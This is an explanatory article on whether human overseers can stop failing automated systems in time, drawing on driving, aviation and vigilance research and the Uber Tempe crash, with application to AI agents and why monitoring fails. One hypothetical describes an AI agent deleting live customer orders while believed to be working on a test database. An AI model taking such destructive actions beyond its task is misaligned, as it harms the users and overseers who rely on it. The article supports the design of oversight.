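# Can Human Overseers Act in Time When AI Systems Fail Suddenly?

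## What must happen before a person can stop a failing system

A human overseer is a person expected to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Pilots oversee autopilots, drivers oversee cars that steer themselves, and office staff oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

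The common claim that "a human can intervene" can be true of some failures and not others. A driver can easily correct a car that drifts slowly on a straight road, but may have no chance when the same car stops steering in a bend at speed. Safety assessors therefore have to ask whether the claim holds for the failure in question, which depends largely on how much time the person has to act. Where it does not hold, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

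### The stages of an interruption

An interruption is a person's action that stops or corrects a system already acting. Take a car that travels round a bend at 60 mph (97 km/h) while its automation steers and the driver watches. Partway round, the automation stops following the bend and gives no warning, so the car runs straight on towards the edge of its lane. Before the driver can prevent this, several things have to happen in order:

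1. The failure begins: the steering no longer follows the road.
2. The failure becomes detectable: the car is far enough off its line for an attentive person to see or feel it.
3. The driver notices that something is wrong.
4. The driver understands what it is: the automation has stopped steering, and is not just taking the bend a little wide.
5. The driver chooses an action, such as steering, braking or both.
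6. The driver acts: hands reach the wheel and turn it.
7. The car responds and begins to change course.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the human response into four steps: detect, understand, decide, and intervene. They add that the steps may overlap and that people need not wait for a complete explanation before intervening. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel because the car feels wrong often does the right thing with little understanding of the problem.

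The delay before a failure becomes detectable is easy to overlook because the person has no part in it. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that runs straight on at 60 mph is only about 18 cm off its line after half a second and 72 cm after one second. Some failures are even harder to detect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe a car in China that ran into a construction vehicle on an expressway in 2022, with its driver assistance switched on and no warning given. When a car fails to recognise an obstacle, the driver may see nothing unusual until the car should have started to brake.

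After noticing a failure, a person still needs time to respond. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) put 32 people in a driving simulator whose automation ran wide in a curve, into the path of oncoming traffic. The 31 who had left the automation on all realised that they had to step in as the car neared or crossed the centre line, but none managed to stay in the lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. For some, this included putting their hands back on the wheel, which is rarely necessary in ordinary driving, because the system allowed drivers to take them off for up to 15 seconds.

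The same study shows how people can choose the wrong action. In another test, the car braked hard for no reason and gave a visual and an audible warning. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator, which is the opposite of what drivers normally do in an emergency. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do this, although half of the group had received an information sheet on how to override the system.

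Overseers in organisations face a further delay. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs to act. A driver can turn the wheel without permission, but an employee who sees an AI agent misbehaving may have to find a colleague with the authority to shut it down, which adds to the response time.

A stop command also takes time to work. Mechanical devices take time to engage after a person acts, according to the human-factors website Visual Expert, and a software stop command has to reach every running copy of an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping one copy may not end the wider activity if other components can continue without it. Stopping the agent also does not reverse effects that have already spread, such as payments it has sent.

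### Time available and time needed

The point of no return is the moment after which no intervention prevents the harm. The time available is the interval from the first sign of the failure that a person could notice to the last moment at which a stop still prevents the harm. The time needed starts at the same first sign and ends when the overseer's action has taken effect. The claim that a person can intervene then comes down to a simple test:

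time needed < time available, on at least a stated share of occasions

Any claim that a person can act in time must state how often, such as on 99 occasions in 100, because response times vary. A design that passes with the average response time may still fail on a large minority of occasions. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 61% of the variation in its drivers' timing came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between people. Picking quicker drivers would therefore remove only the smaller part of the variation.

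Their paper also supplies numbers for the drifting car. A car that runs straight on from a bend of radius R moves sideways, relative to its lane, by roughly x²/2R after travelling a distance x. If it starts in the middle of the lane, at a distance d from the edge, and travels at speed v, it reaches the edge after

t = √(2Rd) / v

If a car travelling at 60 mph in the centre of a 3.65 m lane goes straight where the road bends with a radius of 500 m, it leaves the lane after 1.6 seconds. Mole and colleagues treat the car as a single point. The outer wheels of a car 1.8 m wide would reach the line after about 1.1 seconds, so 1.6 seconds overstates the time available.

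They place the point of no return half a second before the car reaches the edge. The choice is partly a judgement. In their simulator the narrowest margin from which a driver still stayed on the road was 0.46 seconds, but on a few occasions drivers with more time than that ran off it. The simulated car also moved at only 18 mph, and the margin at 60 mph may well be different. Taken at face value, the figures leave the driver 1.1 seconds, and less if the first half-second of drift is too slight to notice. (The half-second already covers the car's response, because it marks the last useful moment for the driver to take over. An assessor who uses it should end the time needed at the driver's action, or the car's response will count twice.)

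The model that Mole and colleagues fitted to their data implies that drivers take about 0.7 seconds on average to respond to a failure this severe, so the average driver would respond in time. But these drivers were about as ready as anyone could be, because they had no traffic to watch and each sat through 192 short trials with a steering fault in every one. Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a best case, and calculate that one more second of delay would take the car out of its lane in over three-quarters of such failures.

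A real crash shows how the stages combine outside the simulator. Li and colleagues reconstructed an October 2022 accident in which a car with driver assistance on entered a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The system was Level 2, which means it steers and controls speed, but the driver is responsible for supervising it throughout.

| Time before impact | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
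| 5 s | Automation on, no warning | 111 km/h |
| 2.4 s | Automatic steering switched off, no warning | 111 km/h |
| 1.75 s | All automation off, car leaving its lane | 111 km/h |
| 0.75 s | Driver braked and steered | 104 km/h |
| 0 s | Car hit the guardrail | 87 km/h |

The driver acted 1.65 seconds after the steering switched off and one second after the car began to leave its lane. That is not slow by the standard of the simulator study by Paula and colleagues, but it was still too late. How much time was available depends on what counts as the first sign. An alert driver might have worried earlier, when the car entered the exit at full speed, but a driver who trusted the car to slow down had nothing to react to until it began to leave its lane. We also cannot separate the time spent noticing the problem from the time spent understanding it or choosing a response, because the record shows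 only when the driver acted.

### Why a laboratory reaction time is the wrong figure

Psychologists have measured human reaction times since the nineteenth century, and the best-known results are very short. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how fast people react when they expect one signal and have one response prepared. They asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 0.23 seconds, or 0.21 after correcting for screen and mouse delays.

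People respond more slowly when they have to choose between actions. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a companion experiment in which largely the same volunteers pressed one button for a blue P and another for any other letter or colour. The average response time rose to 0.55 seconds, and people pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. Response time keeps rising with more options, but by less for each one added.

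Neither figure is a good estimate of how quickly an overseer would respond to a rare, unexpected failure. In the simple task, people knew exactly what the signal would look like and that the next one would come within two seconds. They had practised and already had a finger on the button. An overseer has none of these advantages. The average also excludes responses slower than one second, which the researchers counted as misses, but whether a safety claim holds depends on the slow responses.

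Drivers brake faster when they expect the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, 2016) quotes typical values from an earlier review of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when drivers fully expect the event, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as an object suddenly entering the car's path. These values are rough and vary with urgency. They also describe people who are driving, and so have a reason to watch the road. For steering, Paula and colleagues give an expected range of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for a surprised driver in manual control, well below the times they measured when automation was steering.

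Two reactions, startle and surprise, can add to the delay. Startle is an involuntary bodily reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud noise. Surprise is the mental response to events that do not match a person's expectations, and it can occur with or without startle.

Measurements from real roads can also mislead if timing starts too late. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of self-driving test cars, gives average reaction times of 0.83 seconds for Google's drivers and 0.84 seconds for Mercedes-Benz's. Under the California rule behind these figures, timing started when the car alerted the driver, so they exclude the time a driver needs to notice a failure without an alert. The Mercedes-Benz figures also had a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds, larger than the average, so some responses took far longer.

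An alert is of little use if it comes too late. When Li and colleagues tested two cars on a track, the lane-departure warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and the lane-keeping functions switched off at the same moment. A seated volunteer needs about that long to choose between two buttons.

### Approval steps and interruptions

Some designs avoid the race against time. An approval step is a point at which the system waits for a person's consent before it acts. People often call this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches while the system acts by itself, and can interrupt it. Usage is loose, and many writers say "in the loop" for both, so it is safer to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With an approval step, the system waits. Where safety depends on interruption, the system carries on. (Being "out of the loop" is a different matter: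 it describes an overseer who has lost track of what the automation is doing.)

An approval step gives the reviewer as long as the task can wait, but it does not guarantee a good decision. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to refuse and a way to change the outcome. Without these, they write, approval "becomes largely formal". A reviewer with hundreds of requests a day might stop none of them, despite having a formal role in the process.

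Approval also works only for actions that can wait. A car can wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, but it cannot wait for approval of every small steering movement in a bend. The boundary is less obvious with AI agents. A person may approve a task once, and the agent may then take hundreds of steps without asking again. During those steps the person is on the loop, and has to notice a failure and stop it before the point of no return.

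## Estimating how long it takes to notice the failure

Noticing the failure is often the longest and least certain stage of an interruption. A driver who has seen a hazard usually brakes within a second or two, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may see it much later or not at all. An estimate for this stage therefore needs both the share of failures that overseers notice and the time they take to notice them.

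Both figures depend on whether the failure is announced or silent. An announced failure comes with an alarm or a warning message. In a silent failure, the system keeps operating incorrectly and nothing alerts the overseer.

### Announced and silent failures

When an alarm signals a failure, the time to notice it is the delay before the alarm sounds plus the time the person takes to register it. The second part is usually short, and designers can shorten it further. *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* tested 30 people's responses to cockpit alerts and found that they reacted faster when the sounds were shorter and closer together, although the gains shrank as the sounds became more compressed. The delay before the alarm can matter more. For example, a clearer sound would have done little to improve the late lane-departure warnings that Li and colleagues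 tested.

With a silent failure, the overseer has to look at the right thing at the right time and recognise that it is wrong. Suppose an employee checks an AI agent's work every T minutes, and has a probability p of spotting a given fault at each check. The average time to notice is then

T × (1/p − 1/2)

If the employee checks every 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of spotting the fault each time, noticing it takes 15 minutes on average. Catching 99% of faults takes seven checks, or over an hour. These estimates are optimistic because the formula treats the checks as independent, whereas someone who overlooks a fault once may well overlook it again for the same reason.

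Watching continuously would remove the wait between checks, but people find it very hard to keep up.

### How attention declines during a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth designed. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

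Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A half-hour break restored performance fully. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder also restored it fully for a time. But when Mackworth told volunteers to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, they did no better. Telling overseers to stay alert is therefore weak evidence that they will.

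People miss signals even at the start of a watch, before their performance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detection rates started at roughly 85%, 72% and 67%, and fell to about 75% in the best case and just above 50% in the other two. The review also describes experiments from 1958 in which people responded more slowly as the watch went on. In one of them, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses.

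Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of how detection declines during a long watch. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. None of the available studies fully met Teichner's standards, partly because few researchers had properly measured how well people detected the same signals outside a long watch.

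*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but treats its cause as an open problem. People may stop seeing the signals, or they may become more reluctant to report what they see. Several recent studies reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) point to reluctance and lapses of attention rather than weaker perception. The remedy depends on the cause, because a larger display will not help an overseer who saw something odd but waited to be sure.

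In some jobs the decline is small or absent. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that people who read screening mammograms mostly got better with time on task. The study suggests several reasons. A tumour stays on the image until the reader has finished, readers take as long as they need over each case, and they may care more about the result than laboratory volunteers do.

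In a sudden failure, an overseer has neither of the first two advantages, because the signs may last only seconds and the system sets the pace. The mammogram result is more relevant to approval steps, where the evidence stays on the screen until the reviewer decides.

Busier displays do not solve the problem either. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they still missed signals. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal.

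Mackworth's volunteers saw 36 signals an hour, while an overseer of a reliable system may wait months for a real failure. The National Academies report that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the signals are rare. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how well an overseer would do.

### Bainbridge's argument

Better automation can make the overseer's task harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out this argument for factories, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is working. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains step by step why this is likely to fail:

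1. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching.
2. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. An operator will not watch for this effectively if the equipment has behaved well for a long time. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.
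3. To recognise a fault, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like at that moment. This may take special training or displays.
4. A computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check each one as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

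Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". Volunteers in the clock experiments usually caught more than half of the signals, so this is too strong if it means that people never notice failures. But it is fair if the task is to catch nearly every failure, as most safety claims require.

The argument also explains why it is hard to recover after being out of the loop. People who control a process by hand have a mental picture of its current state and what they expect to happen next. Bainbridge notes that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has only been watching the automation lacks it, so if they have to act quickly, they do so with very little information.

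Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a leak holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. By the time the operator sees anything unusual, the process may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore writes that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A design that hides a fault makes it harder to notice and also shortens the time available.

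### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing in unusual detail.

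| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s before | Operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s before | Radar detected the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, but the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s before | Car came out of a bend, with the pedestrian entering the next lane |
| 1.2 s before | System recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second |
| About 1 s before | Operator looked up |
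| 0.2 s before | Alert sounded |
| 0.02 s before | Operator began to steer |
| 0.7 s after | Operator braked |

This failure was silent for almost its whole duration, and the operator heard no alert until it was too late. The system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

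The NTSB judged that an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian while the car was in the bend, but would have had her in view once it reached the straight. The driver would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking at full force. A driver could probably have braked somewhat later than that and still avoided the crash, because at 44 mph the car needed about 21 m to stop and covered that distance in just over a second.

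Almost all of the operator's delay was in noticing the failure. Once she looked up, she steered after about one second and braked after about 1.7 seconds, close to the 1.5 seconds that Markkula quotes for a surprised driver. If she had been looking at the road when the car left the bend and had reacted at the same speed, she would have braked about 2.2 seconds before impact, which would have been in time even by the NTSB's limit.

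The result was very different about 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, when the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging and she took control three seconds later. That isn't fast, although the situation may not have been urgent. In Volvo's simulations, the car's original warning system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for an operator who again took three seconds to respond.

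According to records from the trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, she would have been looking away about one time in three. Even the fastest reactions could not make up for that if a safety claim requires success 99 times in 100.

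The NTSB describes this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less well than they should, usually because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The operator can reasonably be blamed for watching television at the wheel, which broke company rules, but the problem was not limited to one person. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year, although it checked the videos infrequently. An assessor should therefore expect some distraction among overseers, even where the rules forbid it.

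Uber's precautions did little to help operators notice a failure. The company told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens the time needed to act but does not make them look at the road. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second person in each car. After the crash, it brought the second person back and added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

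### False alarms and alarm floods

Earlier alarms would help with many silent failures, but making alarms more sensitive usually produces more false ones. Uber delayed braking by one second because it feared that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system also gave the operator no alert at the start of that second.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a system fails dangerously once a year, and its alarm always detects the failure but also sounds falsely once a day. More than 99% of its alarms are then false. An operator who has learned this will probably check before acting, which delays the response when the alarm is real. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, staff who protect computer networks already have to investigate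 large numbers of security alerts individually, and most of the alerts are false.

In an alarm flood, so many alarms arrive together that the operator cannot sort through them in time. One fault in a large plant can set off alarms on many connected parts, and Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse operators rather than help them. She suggests that the system also analyse the alarms to guide the operator to the right part of the plant. An assessor should measure the time until the operator picks out the alarm that matters, rather than until the first alarm sounds, because an operator who hears twenty alarms has not necessarily noticed the failure that caused them.

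### What evidence an assessor should ask for

The most useful evidence comes from long, uneventful sessions of normal work in which overseers do not know when a failure will come, rather than from short tests in which they expect one.

Many airports collect such evidence by inserting images of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images that security staff inspect (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). This shows how often staff detect threats during real work, and gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. It also makes threats seem more common, which may improve detection, so the results could overestimate how well people would do in a job where threats hardly ever appear.

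The same method could work for overseers of automation, provided that simulated failures are rare and create no real danger. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting it.

When simulated failures are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough results. If overseers catch all of 300 simulated failures in time, an assessor can be about 95% confident that they would catch at least 99% of such failures under the same conditions. At one simulated failure per four-hour shift, this takes 1,200 hours of work. A large team could complete that in a few weeks, but a single overseer could not.

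If an overseer misses a failure entirely, the results should count that as a failure of oversight, not leave it out of the average response time. The assessor should also measure how much of the time overseers were watching. Uber could have checked this with its operator-facing cameras, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

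## Allowing for startle and surprise

Startle and surprise may delay an overseer's response even after they have noticed a failure. A loud bang can disturb a person's movements for a few seconds, and an event that makes no sense can leave them searching for an explanation while the failure continues. Response times from people who knew what would happen leave out much of this delay, so an assessor who starts from them has to add an allowance.

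Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where startle and surprise may have led pilots to mishandle emergencies they had trained for. The experiments behind the common claim that startle impairs thinking for up to 30 seconds support only a weaker claim.

### How startle affects the body

Startle is fast because it begins before a person has worked out what has happened. *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events* (Martin, Murray and Bates) describes two routes through the brain. A short route through the amygdala, a region that responds to threats, triggers the reflex almost at once. The other route analyzes the same signal more fully and can take more than half a second.

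| Time after a loud noise | Typical reaction |
|---|---|
| About 0.05 s | Eyes close |
| Within 0.2 s | Neck and trunk move, and the reflex reaches the hands |
| 0.3 to 1.5 s | Reflex ends, later if it is strong |
| About 4 s | Heart rate peaks |

Startle movements can interfere with a control action. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, list raised shoulders, bent elbows and flexed fingers among them. These can make it harder for someone holding a steering wheel to steer.

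Rivera, Talone and colleagues report in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck* that the startle reflex is stronger in people who are very tense or drowsy. An overseer who has watched a reliable system for hours may well be drowsy when there is a sudden loud noise. A warning does not remove the reflex. Volunteers who knew exactly when a pistol would fire still startled, although less strongly.

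*Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1969) measured how long the disturbance lasts. Thirty male students used a small stick to keep a drifting spot in the centre of a screen, and pressed a button whenever they heard a sound. Two minutes into the test, a 115-decibel burst of noise came through their headphones without warning. Their tracking error rose by 65% over the next five seconds, and more than half of the error in that period came in the first two seconds. Tracking error was still 16% above normal in the following five seconds, then returned to about its earlier level.

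The noise did not delay the students' button presses, which took 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.46 seconds for ordinary tones. In two earlier experiments, people took about 0.9 seconds on average to respond to a startling sound, and the slowest group in one of them took 1.7 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the difference comes from the movement required, because pressing with the thumb goes along with the startle reflex, while other arm and hand movements may have to work against it.

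Startle can also make people less accurate. In 1983 the same two researchers ran an experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, in which people monitored a simulated air traffic control display. Either a loud or a quiet noise signalled a radar failure. Rivera and colleagues report that people made more mistakes after the loud noise. A louder alarm is harder to miss, but it may leave the overseer less able to deal with the problem.

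### How surprise delays understanding

Surprise can come from something that happens or from something that fails to happen, such as a car that does not slow down for a bend. It lasts until the person has made sense of the event. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains this delay with a model of how people interpret what they see.

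In this model, people understand a situation through a frame, a mental structure that groups what they know about it with the procedures that suit it. When something does not fit the frame, they have to look for an explanation. If they cannot find one, they have to replace the frame, which Landman and colleagues call reframing. They cannot choose the right action until they have done so.

Suppose an employee believes an AI agent is tidying up a test copy of a database, then sees customer orders disappearing. They may first assume that the screen is out of date and refresh it, or that a colleague has moved the orders. As long as they believe the agent is working on the test copy, they have no reason to stop it. They may lose most of the time available to intervene, even though they noticed the missing orders at once.

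Reframing takes effort, and stress makes it harder. People may stay confused or settle on a new explanation that is also wrong. A startle can make a surprise worse because it adds stress just when the person needs to think.

A simple surprise causes only a short interruption. Rivera and colleagues cite an experiment in which a surprising event made 78% of volunteers pause a continuous task for about one second on average. But those volunteers did not have to understand the event before carrying on. Reframing can take much longer, depending on how far the event departs from what the person believed.

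### Where the "30 seconds" figure comes from

The figure goes back to experiments that Woodhead published in 1958 and 1959. As Thackray and Touchstone describe them, volunteers matched moving symbols with stationary ones and heard sudden bursts of noise at 100 to 110 decibels. Their performance got worse after the noise and returned to normal within 17 to 31 seconds.

Woodhead was studying noise as a distraction and let the volunteers get used to it beforehand to make it less startling. Thackray and Touchstone therefore questioned whether the same recovery times would apply to a completely unexpected sound, which might disturb people for longer.

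Thackray and Touchstone also compared these results with their own and with those of Vlasak, who startled people with a klaxon. The klaxon disrupted people's tracing of a line for one or two seconds and their mental subtraction for 15 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that most of the loss in performance probably occurs within the first few seconds, and that a smaller loss may last for 10 to 30 seconds. They thought that movement might recover sooner than thinking, but called this tentative.

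Later writers often left out these qualifications, and some gave higher numbers:

- Martin and colleagues write that a strong startle can impair both thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds.
- Rivera and colleagues give 30 to 60 seconds for simple mental tasks. They cite Vlasak, whose figure Thackray and Touchstone report as 15 seconds, and a later paper by Woodhead.
- Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot*, puts the impairment at 30 to 90 seconds.
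- *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) stays closer to the original, with up to 31 seconds on visual matching tasks.

In the early experiments, people did worse at a task for up to 30 seconds after a startle, but none of the experiments showed that people are unable to act for that long. An assessor should therefore expect more mistakes than usual from someone who has to make a decision within half a minute of a startle, but should not add 30 seconds to every response time.

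### Pilots in unexpected emergencies

Surprise has a clearer effect when people have to recognise an emergency and carry out a procedure. In a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, airline pilots took longer to respond to unexpected emergencies and had difficulty applying procedures they had learned. But Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

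Landman and colleagues included such a check when they put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. All the pilots had just practised this recovery. In one run, they knew the stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, the researchers led them to believe they had moved on to a test of flying illusions, and asked them to read a sickness scale beside the throttle just as the stall began. Some pilots had the surprise run first.

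The researchers scored four parts of the recovery procedure, such as lowering the nose before correcting the bank. No pilot got more of them right in the surprise run than in the expected one. Six got the same number right, six got one fewer, three got two fewer and five got three fewer. On average, pilots got 1.35 fewer parts right in the surprise run.

The experiment is better evidence about errors than about delay, because the pilots were looking away when the surprise stall began. All 20 recovered without losing a dangerous amount of height. Some had missed parts of the procedure even when they expected the stall, and Landman and colleagues accept that fuller training might have protected them against surprise.

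Martin and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of the delay. Eighteen pilots each flew two landing approaches by hand in a simulator, in thick cloud. Because they could not see the runway, they had to break off both approaches at 200 feet (61 m) above the ground and climb away. A fire bell and a loud bang sounded at 240 feet on the first approach but not on the second.

Five pilots performed normally, six reacted slightly late and seven did badly. Two of those seven climbed away too early. The other five sank below 100 feet, and two of them landed. The lowest point averaged 130 feet with the noise, compared with 166 feet without it. An airliner on approach descends at roughly 12 feet per second, so the average delay was about three seconds. By the same estimate, the three pilots who climbed away at 56 to 86 feet were seven to nine seconds late.

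These figures are rough. The noise always came on the first approach, so practice may explain some of the improvement on the second. The statistical evidence is also weaker than Martin and colleagues state, because their figures imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, while they give a probability below 0.5%. A later article, *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, also reports considerable impairment in about a third of participants, but its participants may be the same pilots.

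It is unclear whether experience helps. In *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, Kinney (2018) gave students and pilots expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls. People did worse when the event was unexpected, and the results did not differ significantly between students, less experienced pilots and commercial pilots. Those who performed poorly were not more physically aroused than the others. Pilots' eye movements during an unexpected stall suggested that they had not recognised it. An overseer may therefore misunderstand a failure even while calm.

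### Evidence that the effect can be small

Researchers in Toulouse tried to separate startle from surprise in an experiment published in 2025. Forty-five people did computer tasks that imitate cockpit work, such as watching gauges, keeping a cursor on target and responding to radio calls. One group heard a loud noise that the researchers had told them to expect. Another saw the screen's colours invert without warning, and a third got both at once.

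Surprise alone made people sweat more but did not lower their performance. The loud noise led to more mistakes with the radio calls and narrowed the area that people looked at. When the noise and the inverted colours were combined, people were also worse at keeping the cursor on target, and their heart rate stayed high for longer. None of the groups responded more slowly to the gauges.

This does not show that surprise is harmless. The gauges first showed a fault two seconds after the screen changed, when a brief interruption would already have ended. People could also carry on without working out why the colours were inverted, so the experiment did not test reframing.

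Chen and colleagues used a more realistic task. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short flights alone in a moving simulator. During part of each flight, a voice read a digit every 2.5 seconds, and the pilots clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Six of the flights included a problem, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank main display. After each flight, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they were, on scales from 1 to 5.

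Pilots clicked 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point of startle, after allowing for differences between pilots and between flights. The difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 5, the full range, would be only 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no separate effect. The lightning strike received the highest startle ratings, but pilots clicked about as fast after it as during a normal take-off.

The pilots' workload mattered more. After an engine failure, they clicked 0.46 seconds more slowly than on the ground, and their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. In a normal take-off, they were 0.13 seconds slower. On the three flights where they had to correct the aircraft's path by hand, they remained slower for the whole 28 seconds that the researchers measured. They may have been slower because they were busy flying, so this result does not clearly support the 30-second figure. They had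 instructions to put flying first, so the clicks do not measure how quickly they responded to the emergency itself.

Chen and colleagues also found that more experienced pilots slowed down less, which differs from Kinney's result. They cite a 2025 laboratory experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which startle did not impair performance and slightly improved it when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people recover quickly in a laboratory because they face no real threat.

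Incident reports suggest that surprise is a more common problem than startle. Rivera and colleagues examined reports that US airline and commuter crews submitted between 1994 and 2013. In 134 of them, a form of the word "startle" described the crew's own reaction. Only 49 of these involved a sudden, intense event, and none ended badly. In the other 85, the writers probably meant surprise, and another 902 reports used the word "surprise". But crews submit these reports voluntarily, and the analysis left out accident reports, so the worst cases are probably missing.

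*Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* used a keyword search on 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022. Loss of control was 2.4 times more common in reports that mentioned startle or surprise. Losing control of an aircraft is itself startling, so this does not show that startle caused the loss of control.

### Whether training helps

If training removed these effects, an assessor could leave out the allowance for trained overseers. The evidence does not yet justify that.

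*Startle Effect Management* describes a trial that NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, ran with the airline KLM for the European Union's aviation safety agency. Trainers taught 44 pilots to sit back, take a deep breath and check on their colleague when something unexpected happened. The pilots then had to call out what they observed, without interpreting it, before deciding what to do. The training took an hour and a half in a classroom and about an hour in a simulator.

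Instructors rated the behaviour of 19 pilots in simulated failures both before and after the training. The share who called out their observations before interpreting them rose from 42% to 84%, which was the only statistically significant improvement. The share who stayed calm fell from 89% to 79%, a difference of two pilots. The study had no untrained group for comparison at the end, and it used different failures before and after the training, so the training may not explain all the change.

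Two months later, 18 of the pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half had experienced a startling or surprising event since the training, but only one had used the technique to deal with it. NLR suggests that one short session was not enough, and that the training would work better if all crews took it and repeated it regularly.

The technique also takes time. A pilot at cruising altitude can often spare a few seconds to breathe and look around, but a driver whose car is leaving its lane cannot.

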